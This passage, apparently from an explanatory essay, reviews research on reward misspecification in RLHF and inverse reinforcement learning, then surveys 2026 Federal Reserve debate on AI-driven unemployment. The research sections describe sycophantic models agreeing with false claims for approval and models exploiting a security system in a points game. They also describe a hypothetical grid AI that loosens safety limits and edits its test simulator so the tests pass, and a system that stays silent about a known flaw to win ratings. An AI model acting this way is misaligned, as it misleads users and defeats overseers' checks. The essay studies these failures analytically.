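Knox and colleagues have proposed that people instead judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, a quantity called its advantage. Marklund and Van Roy worked out what would happen if the algorithm assumed one theory of choice and people followed another. The table shows whether it would learn a reward that matches people's goals, given unlimited data and a correct transition model:

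| What people actually judge | Algorithm assumes reward in the clip | Algorithm assumes advantage | Algorithm assumes reward plus value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward in the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Reward plus value | No | No | Yes |

The assumption in the last column is the safest, but it has the same weakness as the others in the middle row. Suppose a rater judges by advantage and wrongly believes that a robot moving left off the edge of the grid will reappear next to a treasure on the right. She thinks moving left at the edge is best, so all three methods learn to favour it, and the robot keeps pushing against the wall.

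The remedy also works only if raters can tell from a clip, at least partly, whether they are getting what they want. Clips from an office with no thermometer would show only the valve, so the algorithm would still learn a reward for open valves.

### What raters believe the system can do

In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters also need to know how capable the system is, because the results of an action depend on what the system does next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car drives less well than she expected, her choice may have trained it to take a road where it goes over the edge.

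The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. Before the task, one group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. The researchers recruited 259 people, and 146 passed the quality checks. They randomly removed eight of these to make three equal groups of 46.

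People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes was 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs about a system can change people's choices, but it doesn't show how wrong raters' beliefs usually are.

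Dandekar and colleagues also calculate how much such an error can cost. Suppose a rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, compared with its value given what the trained system can do. The system's expected total reward then falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With δ at 1, the loss is at most 10 if γ is 0.9 and at most 100 if γ is 0.99. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and never choose carelessly, that training follows every choice, and that the system can learn a separate action for each state.

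When there are several errors, they put the largest into the same formula, which can be too optimistic. If a rater overrates one action by 1 and underrates the best action in the same state by 1, she may choose the overrated action even though it is worse by almost 2.

A simulation on a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the simulated rater thought it did. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. When the agent acted at random half the time, for example, it scored −7.4 with a rater who knew this and −8.5 with one who thought it never acted at random. At the remaining level, where the agent acted at random 10% of the time, it did better with a rater who thought it never did (3.1) than with one who knew the true rate (1.5).

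Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to tell raters about a system's known limits and to show them examples of its current behaviour as training goes on. They warn that these examples must be representative. A developer that showed only examples of good driving could steer raters towards the answers it wanted.

### What raters believe the system did

Raters can also be wrong about what a clip shows. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball. The usual method then rewards the system for putting the hand there. Lang and Forré propose that the algorithm should instead apply the approval to the grasp the raters thought they saw.

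In their framework, people judge behaviour by features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. A rating adds up what each feature is worth to the rater, weighted by how strongly she believes that feature is present. Suppose she gives 5 points to a video in which she believes the robot grasped and lifted the ball. The algorithm can't infer from this rating alone how many points are for the grasp and how many are for the lift. If she gives 2 points to another video in which she believes the robot grasped the ball but didn't lift it, then a grasp is worth 2 points and a lift is worth 3.

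Lang and Forré call a model of the rater's beliefs complete when no such ambiguity remains. The model is complete if the combinations of features she believes she has seen are varied enough to account for every combination that can really occur. If she never believes she has seen a grasp without a lift, but the robot can produce one, the algorithm won't be able to determine the value of that outcome.

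Nobody can list every feature a rater uses, so Lang and Forré also consider a model that doesn't match those features exactly. It can replace the exact model if it is complete and can represent every set of goals and ratings that the exact model allows. They suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models, but their theoretical paper doesn't test this. They cite experiments in which language models misled raters who lacked the time or skill to check the answers. Researchers have since studied sycophancy, a system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as an equilibrium.

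### When the algorithm's own model is wrong

The algorithm's model of the world may also be wrong. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), the algorithm has to infer the true state from noisy observations, using a transition model learned from data. An error in that model distorts its estimate of what happened in each clip, and therefore the reward it learns.

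Zolnouri and Cayci divide the error in the learned reward into three parts. One comes from having a limited number of comparisons and shrinks as raters make more of them. Another comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the calculation stable. The third comes from using the wrong model and remains however many comparisons raters make. A developer with a poor reward function therefore can't assume that more comparisons will fix it.

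Errors about hidden states can also build up from one step to the next. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that when a number α is below 1, the expected error in the algorithm's beliefs is at most 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error added at each step. If α is 0.5, for example, the limit is twice that bound. α is small when the next state depends little on the present one, so that old mistakes soon stop mattering. If α is 1 or more, their proof gives no guarantee. They also assume that raters judge clips by the rewards in them, so their result doesn't address conflation.

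The guarantees are weaker still for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers people's goals from what they do. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) suppose that a person acts on one transition model while the algorithm interprets her actions using another. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. If the two transition models differ at all, the algorithm can't guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the reward function it infers and the true one. Reward functions 0.5 apart have almost nothing in common. The result holds under all three usual assumptions about how people's actions follow from their goals.

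Even a tiny difference can matter. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B, and the algorithm assumes each is equally likely. Raising the reward for arriving in A by 1,000 and lowering the reward for arriving in B by 1,000 would then leave the action's average reward unchanged. Someone who made the same assumption would behave the same way under either reward function, so her behavior can't show which is right. But if the true chance of reaching A is 51%, the change adds 510 − 490 = 20 to the average reward, which could easily make the action the best choice.

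An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached a similar result, but it required the learned reward to give exactly the same best policies as the true one. It noted that if the two transition models were close, the policies would presumably be similar. The 2024 result allows for approximate answers and is still negative. However, it is a worst-case result, since Skalse and Abate prove that some reward functions lead to large errors, not that typical ones do. They suggest that developers might avoid the problem by ruling out some reward functions in advance, as long as they don't rule out the true one.

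Clips may be more informative than actions alone. Marklund and Van Roy point out that a clip shows the rater what happened after each action, so her choice can reveal whether she liked the result. Someone who watches the engineer open the valve each morning learns only what the engineer expects opening it to do.

### Choosing between the remedies

Instructing raters is the easiest remedy when somebody knows the truth. In the office example, one sentence about the heat pump would be enough. But if the developer shares the raters' false belief, the instructions will repeat it, and raters who might have disagreed will make the same mistake. Instruction also doesn't prevent conflation, even when the raters' beliefs are correct. It may help them value the waiting room more accurately, but the usual method will still treat that value as a reward.

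Learning reward and value separately can help whether the raters are right or wrong, and the developer doesn't need to know which. It requires more data and relies on a particular theory of how people choose. Developers can also remove the effect of raters' expectations without a new algorithm by showing pairs of clips that end in the same state, because the values then cancel. Such pairs are easy to arrange on a grid, but it is hard to see how two different answers from a language model could end in the same state.

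Modelling the raters' beliefs is the hardest of the three, because the developer has to know at least roughly what the raters thought they saw. But it may be the only one that helps when the clips hide the outcome and nobody can add the missing information. Marklund and Van Roy suggest combining their method with a model of what raters can observe. A developer would need both for an office without a thermometer, where a rater is wrong about whether the room in the clip is warm and about whether the valve will warm it later.

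## When more data or more capability does not remove the error, 2026

More data or more capability may not fix a flawed objective. In the economists' models, a government could collect data for a century without finding its mistake, and the office controller would have ignored the heat pump even with a complete plan of the pipework. People who worry little about flawed objectives often expect AI progress to fix them, because a system that keeps learning might correct its wrong beliefs and a more capable one might serve even a badly written objective well. Two papers from 2026 examine these hopes with theorems about AI systems.

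### One number for two questions

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the economics of wrong models to sycophancy. In their model, a user states something false, and the system either agrees or gives an honest correction. A rater, either a person or a reward model, then approves of the answer or doesn't, and the system tries to win approval. Agreeing wins approval with probability p_S and correcting with probability p_H. The system knows neither probability.

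A system could learn separately how often agreeing and correcting each win approval, but Xu and colleagues assume that theirs has only a single number, θ. In its model, agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. It therefore can't represent a rater who usually likes both answers, or one who usually dislikes both.

To this system, an approved agreement and a rejected correction are the same evidence, since both suggest that agreeing pays. The θ that best fits its experience is the share of rounds that ended in one of those two ways:

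θ\* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

Here π is the share of rounds in which the system agreed. The system agrees if θ\* is above 0.5 and corrects the user if θ\* is below 0.5. Because the formula includes π, the system's actions affect what it comes to believe.

Suppose p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.9, so honesty is better. A system that always agrees wins approval 60% of the time and sets θ at 0.6. It infers that correcting would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. After a million rounds its approval rate is still 60%, as it predicted. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the system gets 30 fewer approvals per hundred rounds than it would by being honest.

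If the same system starts out honest, it gets approval 90% of the time, sets θ at 0.1 and stays honest, so which habit it keeps depends on its history.

The main theorem on sycophancy covers every combination of the two probabilities. Leaving out the borderline cases, it gives these long-run results:

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | System with one number | System that knows both probabilities |
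| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Always agrees | Always agrees |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Always corrects | Always corrects |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either, depending on its history | Whichever wins more approval |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Keeps switching | Whichever wins more approval |

The system in the last row keeps switching because each answer wins approval less often than it expected, which makes it expect more from the other answer. If agreeing wins approval 30% of the time, the system estimates that correcting would win it 70% of the time. When it tries correcting and wins approval only 40% of the time, it estimates that agreeing would win it 60% of the time.

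Xu and colleagues conclude that to make such a system honest, developers must both reward honesty more than agreement and push approval for agreement below one half. The same mathematics applies to hallucination if a fluent false answer replaces agreement and a true but less polished one replaces correction.

### How much depends on the restriction

The boundary at one half comes from the assumption that the two probabilities add up to 1. If the system's model had them add up to 1.4, the boundary would be 0.7. In the example, a system that won approval 60% of the time by agreeing would then predict approval 80% of the time for correcting, so it would switch to correcting.

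The comparison in the last column of the table gives the unrestricted system the true probabilities as well as a better model. A system with two separate numbers that never corrected anyone would have no data on corrections, and might also keep agreeing. The restriction makes a difference once the system experiments. If it corrects the user in one round out of ten, a system with two numbers will soon learn that corrections win approval 90% of the time. For the system with one number, θ\* is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it still prefers to agree. It would have to correct the user in more than one round out of five before that preference changed.

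The restriction is hard to believe as a literal description of a large language model, because a model that can read its past answers and their scores can count the approvals for each kind of answer. Xu and colleagues offer the single number as a simple, representative case of a system that confuses agreement with quality. Their theorem proves that a system can be trapped in this way, but they don't measure whether current chatbots or any other real systems are. A similar limit is more plausible in narrow software whose designers choose the variables, such as the hospital risk score, which had one number for both spending and illness.

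### Six language models agree or correct

Xu and colleagues then tested six language models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. In each round, a simulated user said something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model had to choose AGREE or CORRECT. It then received a score of 1 with probability p_S or p_H, and otherwise 0. Its instructions were to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check its history for what earned points. The researchers put each model's ten most recent rounds in its prompt and did not retrain it, so it could learn only from those rounds. They tried 100 combinations of p_S and p_H, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each, and measured behaviour in the last fifth of each run.

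The typical model almost never agreed with the false statement when only honesty earned a high reward, and the models agreed nearly every time when only agreement did. They switched most often when both answers earned low rewards, and their behaviour varied widely when both earned high ones.

This matches the table, but simpler explanations would too. The wide variation comes from pooling all the settings in which both answers brought a high reward. In about half of those settings, agreement brought the higher reward, so even a system that knew both probabilities would always agree in some settings and never in others.

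The switching shows that the models didn't know the true probabilities. But a model with no theory of what raters like, which repeated an answer after a 1 and changed it after a 0, would also switch most when both answers had low approval rates. It would switch in about 65% of rounds with approval rates of 30% and 40%, and in 16% with rates of 60% and 90%. So the experiment gives little evidence for the single number.

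### Beliefs that no evidence can change

A second model in the same paper concerns deception. The AI can report honestly and earn a certain 10 points, or it can try to exploit a security system, earning 100 points if it is not caught and losing 100 if it is. The two choices have the same expected score when the probability of being caught is 0.45, because 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10.

This time, the system's estimate of the probability of being caught is restricted to a range. If the range stops at 0.1, the system will keep exploiting even if it is caught every time, because its highest possible estimate is still too low to deter it. If the range starts at 0.9, the system will never exploit. If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45, a system that reports honestly learns nothing about the risk, so its good behaviour depends on a belief that it never tests.

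Xu and colleagues ran this game on the same six models. In one version of the instructions, they told the model that it estimated the risk at under 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The models went on exploiting nearly every time, even when every attempt failed. In another version, they put the estimate above 90%, and the models almost never exploited, even when no attempt would have failed. In a third, they told the model to estimate the risk from its results but to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. The models then exploited less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely when it was above 45%.

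The models followed instructions about what to believe, and in the first version those instructions also told the model to ignore its failures. The result therefore doesn't show that the models would form such beliefs by themselves or be unable to give them up, though the researchers present it as confirmation that a system's prior beliefs determine whether it is safe.

From this model, Xu and colleagues draw a remedy they call subjective model engineering. Developers would build systems that can't hold the beliefs that make unsafe actions attractive, for example by setting a minimum for the risk that one component can report. This could work for an action that is never acceptable. For anything else, it would build the designer's beliefs into the system in a way that evidence couldn't correct. An engineer who wrongly thinks that heat pumps catch fire could build a controller that always treats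 them as dangerous, and it would leave the room cold however safe the heat pump proved to be.

### When the system knows everything except the goal

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses the second hope, that more capability will remove the error. Its agent has no false beliefs and knows the exact probability of every outcome under every policy. The designer's true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, but it is too complicated to write down, so she gives the agent a proxy. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is "consequentialist" because it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them.

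Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average value is below a threshold V† that lies between two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy someone could choose without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. They compare this policy to a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and is useless but harmless. The second is the value of what happens when a very capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward function and rearranges the world to suit it. They expect the second to be far lower.

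According to the main theorem, a proxy that avoids catastrophe has to satisfy

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V†, v)

I(r\*; r̂) is the information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r\*. A capable agent that tried to bring about a particular outcome would succeed with some probability, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the highest such average for any outcome. The number v is the average value of maximising an arbitrary reward function, plus half the standard deviation. The function d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outcome distributions of two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v.

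If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.01, d is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A rater's choice between two clips supplies at most one bit, so developers would need at least 2.3 billion choices.

The factor 1/p is there because the agent may be unable to bring about the outcomes the designer had in mind. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will produce whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward. A designer who doesn't know which group it will be has to make sure that the outcome with the highest proxy reward in each group is reasonably good. At about 2.3 bits per group, that takes about 2,300 bits.

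Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an AI system maintaining a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list of alternatives might have millions or billions of entries. These figures are illustrative rather than estimated from data. The 2.3 billion bits in the example would fit in a file of about 290 megabytes. Whether a safe objective is impractical to write depends on how rare good outcomes are and how hard it is to predict which ones are attainable.

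The proof also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't infer how much the designer likes one outcome from how much they like another. Real preferences are much more correlated. Someone who dislikes working at 12°C, for example, will also dislike 11°C. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. If "the room is warm" is one group and a capable controller can nearly always reach it, p is close to 1 and the minimum falls to a few bits. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together, so grouping them wouldn't make p much larger.

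### Does the theorem cover a false causal assumption?

The paper's example of a catastrophe contains two such assumptions. An AI system manages the software of an electricity grid, and its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The system reduces outages by loosening the limits, and it changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers assumed that fewer outages meant a healthier grid and that passing the tests meant the grid would hold. Those assumptions may have been reasonable as long as nobody could move the limits or edit the simulator, but the system's ability to do both made them false.

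The theorem fits other cases less well because it assumes that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy does not otherwise depend on the environment. A designer who rewards a means to a goal usually breaks this assumption. For example, the office engineer rewarded the valve because she knew her office had a boiler, and in a different office she might have rewarded something else.

A designer who knows which of the 1,000 groups is attainable only has to make the proxy right for that group, which takes 2.3 bits instead of 2,300. If she is wrong about the group, her proxy ranks the options that exist more or less at random, and a capable agent will pursue whichever one ranks first. The condition holds for a designer whose belief is unrelated to the facts, such as an engineer who would reward the valve in any office. For designers whose beliefs are usually right, the theorem doesn't establish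 what greater capability will do.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a controller can open the valve or run the heat pump each day, but not both, and only one of them heats the room. The engineer gives 1 point for the valve. The controller's optimisation pressure, λ, sets how strongly it favours points over choosing at random:

| Optimisation pressure | Warm days if the valve heats the room | Warm days if the heat pump does |
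| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random choice) | 50% | 50% |
| Mild (λ = 0.4) | 60% | 40% |
| Full | 100% | 0% |

If the engineer is right in nine offices out of ten, full optimisation gives 90% warm days on average, compared with 58% for mild optimisation. Greater capability raises the average but makes results worse in the tenth office, where the engineer is wrong. In simulations by Pan and colleagues, who knew the proxies were wrong, larger networks did worse with five of the nine proxies.

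The λ in this table comes from Goldilocks' Law, another result by Marklund and colleagues. They prove that however few bits a designer can supply, some proxy, optimised at some level of pressure, does better on average than the best uninformed policy. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others once the facts are known. The theorem shows only that a helpful proxy exists. In the office with the heat pump, the engineer's proxy does harm at every pressure above zero, so limiting capability reduces her loss but does not turn it into a gain.

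Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to an earlier version or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues accept that this also limits how useful a system can be. They suggest a system could instead keep learning what people want as it works, by taking feedback, asking about outcomes it is unsure of and learning from its surroundings. They leave the question of when this prevents catastrophe to future work. If an objective rests on a false causal assumption, this approach would help only if the feedback concerned the end goal.

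According to the abstract, the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. The conclusion adds the caveat that developers often stop training early and then deploy a fixed system, which isn't explicitly maximising an objective. The theorem doesn't establish whether such a system still behaves as if it were maximising one.

### Searching for traps before deployment

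*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) presents a method of searching for the kind of equilibrium that Esponda and Pouzo defined in 2016. It applies to sequential problems, in which each action affects the next state. A developer might hope to use it to calculate in advance where a system's learning could get stuck.

If the list of possible models is short, the developer can check each one in turn. The developer uses a linear program to find the best policy under that model, calculates how often the policy would visit each state in the real environment, and measures how well every model on the list fits the resulting data. If the model used to find the policy fits best, that model and policy form an equilibrium.

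The general versions of the method have problems. The first, as printed, omits the requirement that the policy be optimal under the model, so it would accept any policy together with whichever model best fits its data. The requirement is easy to add.

The second version measures each model's misfit on the data that the model's own best policy produces, then selects the model with the smallest misfit. Zhu and Han state without proof that the result is always an equilibrium, but the sycophancy model gives a counterexample. With approval rates of 30% for agreeing and 40% for correcting, the search selects θ = 0.5 and a system that always corrects the user. However, θ = 0.6 perfectly fits the data this system produces, and a system with that belief would start agreeing. The search fails because it never compares two models on the same data.

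This version can also miss a trap. With approval rates of 60% and 90%, the honest habit and the sycophantic habit each fit their own data perfectly, so the search could return the honest one and leave the developer unaware of the sycophantic one.

Zhu and Han tested an online version of the method on a problem with three states and two actions. The method chose among four models, which they made by mixing different amounts of noise into the true model. Over 1,500 rounds, it came to select the least noisy model about 82% of the time. This shows that the method can find a good model in a tiny problem, but they report no test on a problem with a known trap.

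To serve as a check before deployment, the method needs the true transition model or live runs of the system, plus a list of the models that the system might hold. Both may be available for a small industrial controller with a good simulator, but nobody can write such a list for a large language model. Zhu and Han also assume that every policy eventually visits every state, which excludes cases of permanent damage. The method also checks for errors only in the system's beliefs and takes the reward as given, so it would pass an office controller that has an accurate model of the heat pump but is rewarded for the valve.

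### Can the system tell its designer?

Unlike the office controller, a language model can talk. It may also know more about cause and effect than the person instructing it. According to Xu and colleagues, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must learn the causal structure behind its data to cope well with varied conditions. A capable model might therefore notice a false assumption and point it out before anyone acts on it. The health score is a promising case because the research on unequal spending was already in print. The heat pump is harder because no published text describes the pipes in one particular office.

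This is the best reason to expect progress to help, and it addresses part of the problem, because most of the systems in the earlier chapters had no way to object. But knowing that an assumption is false doesn't give a system a reason to mention it. The agent in the catastrophe theorem, for example, knows everything about its environment and uses that knowledge to collect more proxy reward.

Training on human approval can reward a system for staying silent about a problem. Suppose 30% of raters know about the heat pump. They approve of an answer that points it out 90% of the time, and of one that silently opens the valve 10% of the time. The other raters approve of the first answer 30% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Overall, the first answer is approved 48% of the time and the second 66%. A system that learns these rates accurately will open the valve without mentioning the heat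 pump. Mentioning it gets more approval only when more than about 43% of raters know about it.

In the flat-earth experiment, all six language models usually agreed with the user when the score rewarded agreement, although they had been trained on many explanations that the earth is round. In the security game, they followed an instruction to assume a low risk even though the prompt included their own recent failures.

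Neither experiment fairly tested whether a model would warn a real designer. Each task was openly a game for points, no real user depended on the answer, and the models could choose only between two fixed actions. A model that could write freely might have followed the instruction and added a warning. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and several were small versions. The results do show that a model's knowledge of the truth isn't enough to prevent the error when the stated objective rewards agreement.

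A designer could use a separate model to raise objections, and reward it for finding assumptions that turn out to be false. The model's reward would then no longer depend on whether the designer liked its answer, but somebody would still have to find out which objections were right.

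## The Federal Reserve's employment goal and unemployment caused by AI, 2026

In 2026, Federal Reserve officials argued publicly about the assumption that a central bank has some way of creating jobs. The Fed's goal of maximum employment rests on that assumption. The law that sets this goal also tells the Fed to maintain the growth of money.

The Fed is usually thought to raise employment by lowering its short-term interest rate. Mortgages and business loans then tend to become cheaper, so households and firms borrow and spend more, and firms hire people to meet the extra demand. Hiring rises only if a lack of customers was holding it back and the people out of work can do the jobs on offer, and AI could undermine both conditions.

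### One jobless rate, two decisions

If a furniture factory lays off workers because orders have fallen, lower interest rates can bring back the orders and the jobs. Economists call this kind of job loss cyclical or demand-driven unemployment. If a call centre replaces its staff with software, lower rates may bring in more calls, but the software will answer them. The former staff are structurally unemployed, because employers no longer need the work they know how to do. Lower rates would still raise spending elsewhere, so hospitals and builders would compete for nurses and electricians. Wages and prices would rise while most of the call-centre workers were still looking for work.

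Suppose unemployment is 5% and inflation is at the Fed's 2% target. The natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which inflation holds steady. For each percentage point that unemployment is above the natural rate, inflation falls by half a percentage point over the next year, and it rises by the same amount for each point below.

| | Weak demand | Structural change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobless rate | 5% | 5% |
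| Natural rate | 4% | 6% |
| Inflation after a year at 5% unemployment | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Sensible decision | Cut rates | Raise rates |

If the Fed mistakes the second case for the first and cuts rates until unemployment is 4%, inflation rises by a percentage point a year and reaches 5% after three years. If it makes the opposite mistake and raises rates until unemployment is 6%, one worker in a hundred loses a job unnecessarily.

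A wrong guess would eventually show up in inflation, so this error is not self-confirming, unlike the government's error in Sargent's model. But the Fed could take years to notice it. If each point of unemployment moved inflation by only a tenth of a point, inflation in the two cases would differ by 0.2 points after a year, and a change in oil prices or tariffs could easily hide that.

The jobless rate can also understate the problem, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose that out of 1,000 adults, 600 have jobs and 25 are looking, which gives a jobless rate of 4%. If AI displaces 50 workers and they all keep looking, the rate rises to 12%. If they all stop looking, it rises to only 4.3%.

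### The limits of rate cuts

In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Fed governor Lisa Cook (2026) said that in a productivity boom caused by AI, the economy could keep growing strongly while unemployment rose. The added unemployment might not reflect slack, meaning workers and equipment left idle by weak demand. Lower interest rates might not reduce it without adding to inflation, and she thought education and workforce policies might be better suited to the problem.

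Raphael Bostic, who was about to step down as president of the Atlanta Fed, made a similar case in an interview that Zawya carried in February. He said that the economy's structure was changing, so a given jobless rate no longer meant what it used to. The jobless rate was 4.3% in January, and the typical Fed official estimated its long-run level at 4.2%, so a modest change in that estimate could reverse the case for a rate cut. Bostic argued that interest rates did not need to fall much further, if at all, and that elected officials were better placed to help with jobless benefits and retraining.

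Bostic also said the Fed cut rates three times in 2025 because officials were worried about the labour market, based on evidence from particular groups such as recent graduates and African Americans. Cook lists a rise in unemployment among recent graduates as one sign that the move to AI has begun, since some employers now use AI for entry-level tasks. If AI caused most of that rise, rate cuts could do little to reduce it. The graduates' unemployment rate alone isn't enough to tell whether this was the case or whether employers were simply hiring less, which would have made the cuts the right response.

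### Barr's three scenarios

Michael Barr, another governor, doubted that anyone could yet say how AI would affect work, and set out three possibilities in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026).

In the first scenario, firms adopt AI gradually, as they did earlier technologies. Some jobs disappear, but people retrain or find other work, and unemployment rises only somewhat and temporarily. In the second, which he called a "jobless boom", AI spreads so fast that a large share of the population becomes essentially unemployable. In the third, progress stalls for lack of data, electricity or capital, and the main danger is to the financial system rather than to jobs.

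The scenarios matter for monetary policy because unemployment caused by AI need not be structural. If investors lose faith in AI and stop funding data centres, construction workers and engineers will lose their jobs because demand has fallen, and lower rates can reduce that sort of unemployment. A jobless boom would mostly produce structural unemployment, and gradual adoption might produce some of both. A Fed that treated all AI-related job losses as structural would therefore make a mistake too.

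Barr acknowledged that officials could find it hard to tell structural from cyclical changes as they happened, and that only some parts of the labour market might be changing structurally. Discussing productivity in May, New York Fed president John Williams also called it "extraordinarily difficult" to identify structural change in real time, according to Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026).

Waiting for better evidence can also harm workers. Barr cited research showing that people who start their careers in a weak labour market can earn less for years. If the Fed does not respond to demand-driven unemployment because it looks structural, some of the damage may last after demand recovers.

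### Warsh's argument for lower rates

Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman in May 2026, had drawn a different conclusion about the same technology. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) summarises the theory that if AI lets businesses produce more with the same resources, the economy can grow faster without inflation, which gives the Fed more room to lower rates.

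Output per hour grew by about 2.4% a year over the three years to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. If total hours worked grow by 0.5% a year, the economy can expand by about 2.9% a year at the newer pace and 2.0% at the older one. If spending grew by 2.5% after inflation, that would be too much at the older pace but too little to keep everyone employed at the newer one, and in that case the Fed should cut rates. If the Fed relied on the old figure when the newer one was correct, it could keep people out of work to prevent inflation that would not have occurred.

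This argument is serious and concerns employment as much as inflation, but the productivity figures are weak evidence that AI caused the faster growth. Axios notes that productivity began rising quickly before most companies had adopted AI. Barr attributes the faster growth to the pandemic, when a worker shortage led firms to invest in labour-saving technology and many people started businesses. In *The AI Moment?*, a February essay, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly wrote that most studies of the whole economy had found limited evidence of a significant AI effect on productivity.

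Other officials objected to the timing. Firms have to build data centres before they can benefit from them, and building uses electricity, chips and workers now. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, warned in February that this demand could raise inflation temporarily, according to Newsmax's *Fed's Jefferson Optimistic About Job Market, Inflation* (2026).

Another, longer-lasting objection involves the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. If AI makes investment more profitable, firms will want to borrow more, and the neutral rate will rise. If it rose from 3% to 3.75%, a Fed rate of 3.5% would go from slowing the economy to slightly stimulating it. So even a real productivity boom might call for higher rates. Barr concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Cook thought the neutral rate might be higher for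 now but could fall later, for example if AI shifted income towards well-off people.

Bostic and Warsh could both be partly right, because AI might let firms produce more and also leave some workers without jobs they can do. Whether inflation then falls depends on whether spending keeps up with what the economy can produce, and none of the officials could measure that directly. Warsh (2026) said in his August speech *In Our Time*, at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, that officials "can only infer" what is happening on the supply side.

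### What the Fed did, and what the job figures show

In June, Warsh announced five task forces to reform the Fed, including one on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). The AI task force has to assess how fast and how widely AI is changing the economy, and what that means for the Fed's employment and inflation goals. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists its leaders as Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive.

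All three have ties to companies that have invested in AI. They know the technology well but may expect too much from it, and a group that studied displaced workers might start from different assumptions. Warsh told Congress that the Fed was "not outsourcing anything" and would make the decisions itself, according to FedScoop. In August he added that the task forces' recommendations would not affect current policy.

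By then, Fed policy had moved away from his earlier argument. Inflation was 3.7% over the previous year and unemployment was 4.1%, and Warsh said the Fed's main focus should be on prices. In September the Fed raised its rate by a quarter point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Jefferson Says Higher Yields Signal Investors Are Reassessing Outlook*. The Fed left the rate there in October.

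In mid-November, Warsh opened a conference that was part of the task force's work. He said AI could sustain much faster growth, but he spent more time than before on the risks, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices that could push up unemployment. He didn't mention inflation, according to WOKV's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*.

Jefferson had addressed inflation a few days earlier. Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation* quotes his view that AI will raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually". Meanwhile, data centres' demand for memory chips was raising the prices of other products that contain them. On 19 November he called AI a shock that affects supply and demand at different times, which makes it especially hard for central bankers to handle. Asianet Newsable's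 *Fed’s Jefferson Says AI Buildout Exerting Upward Pressure On Inflation* reports that he also said AI could displace some workers and create new jobs and businesses.

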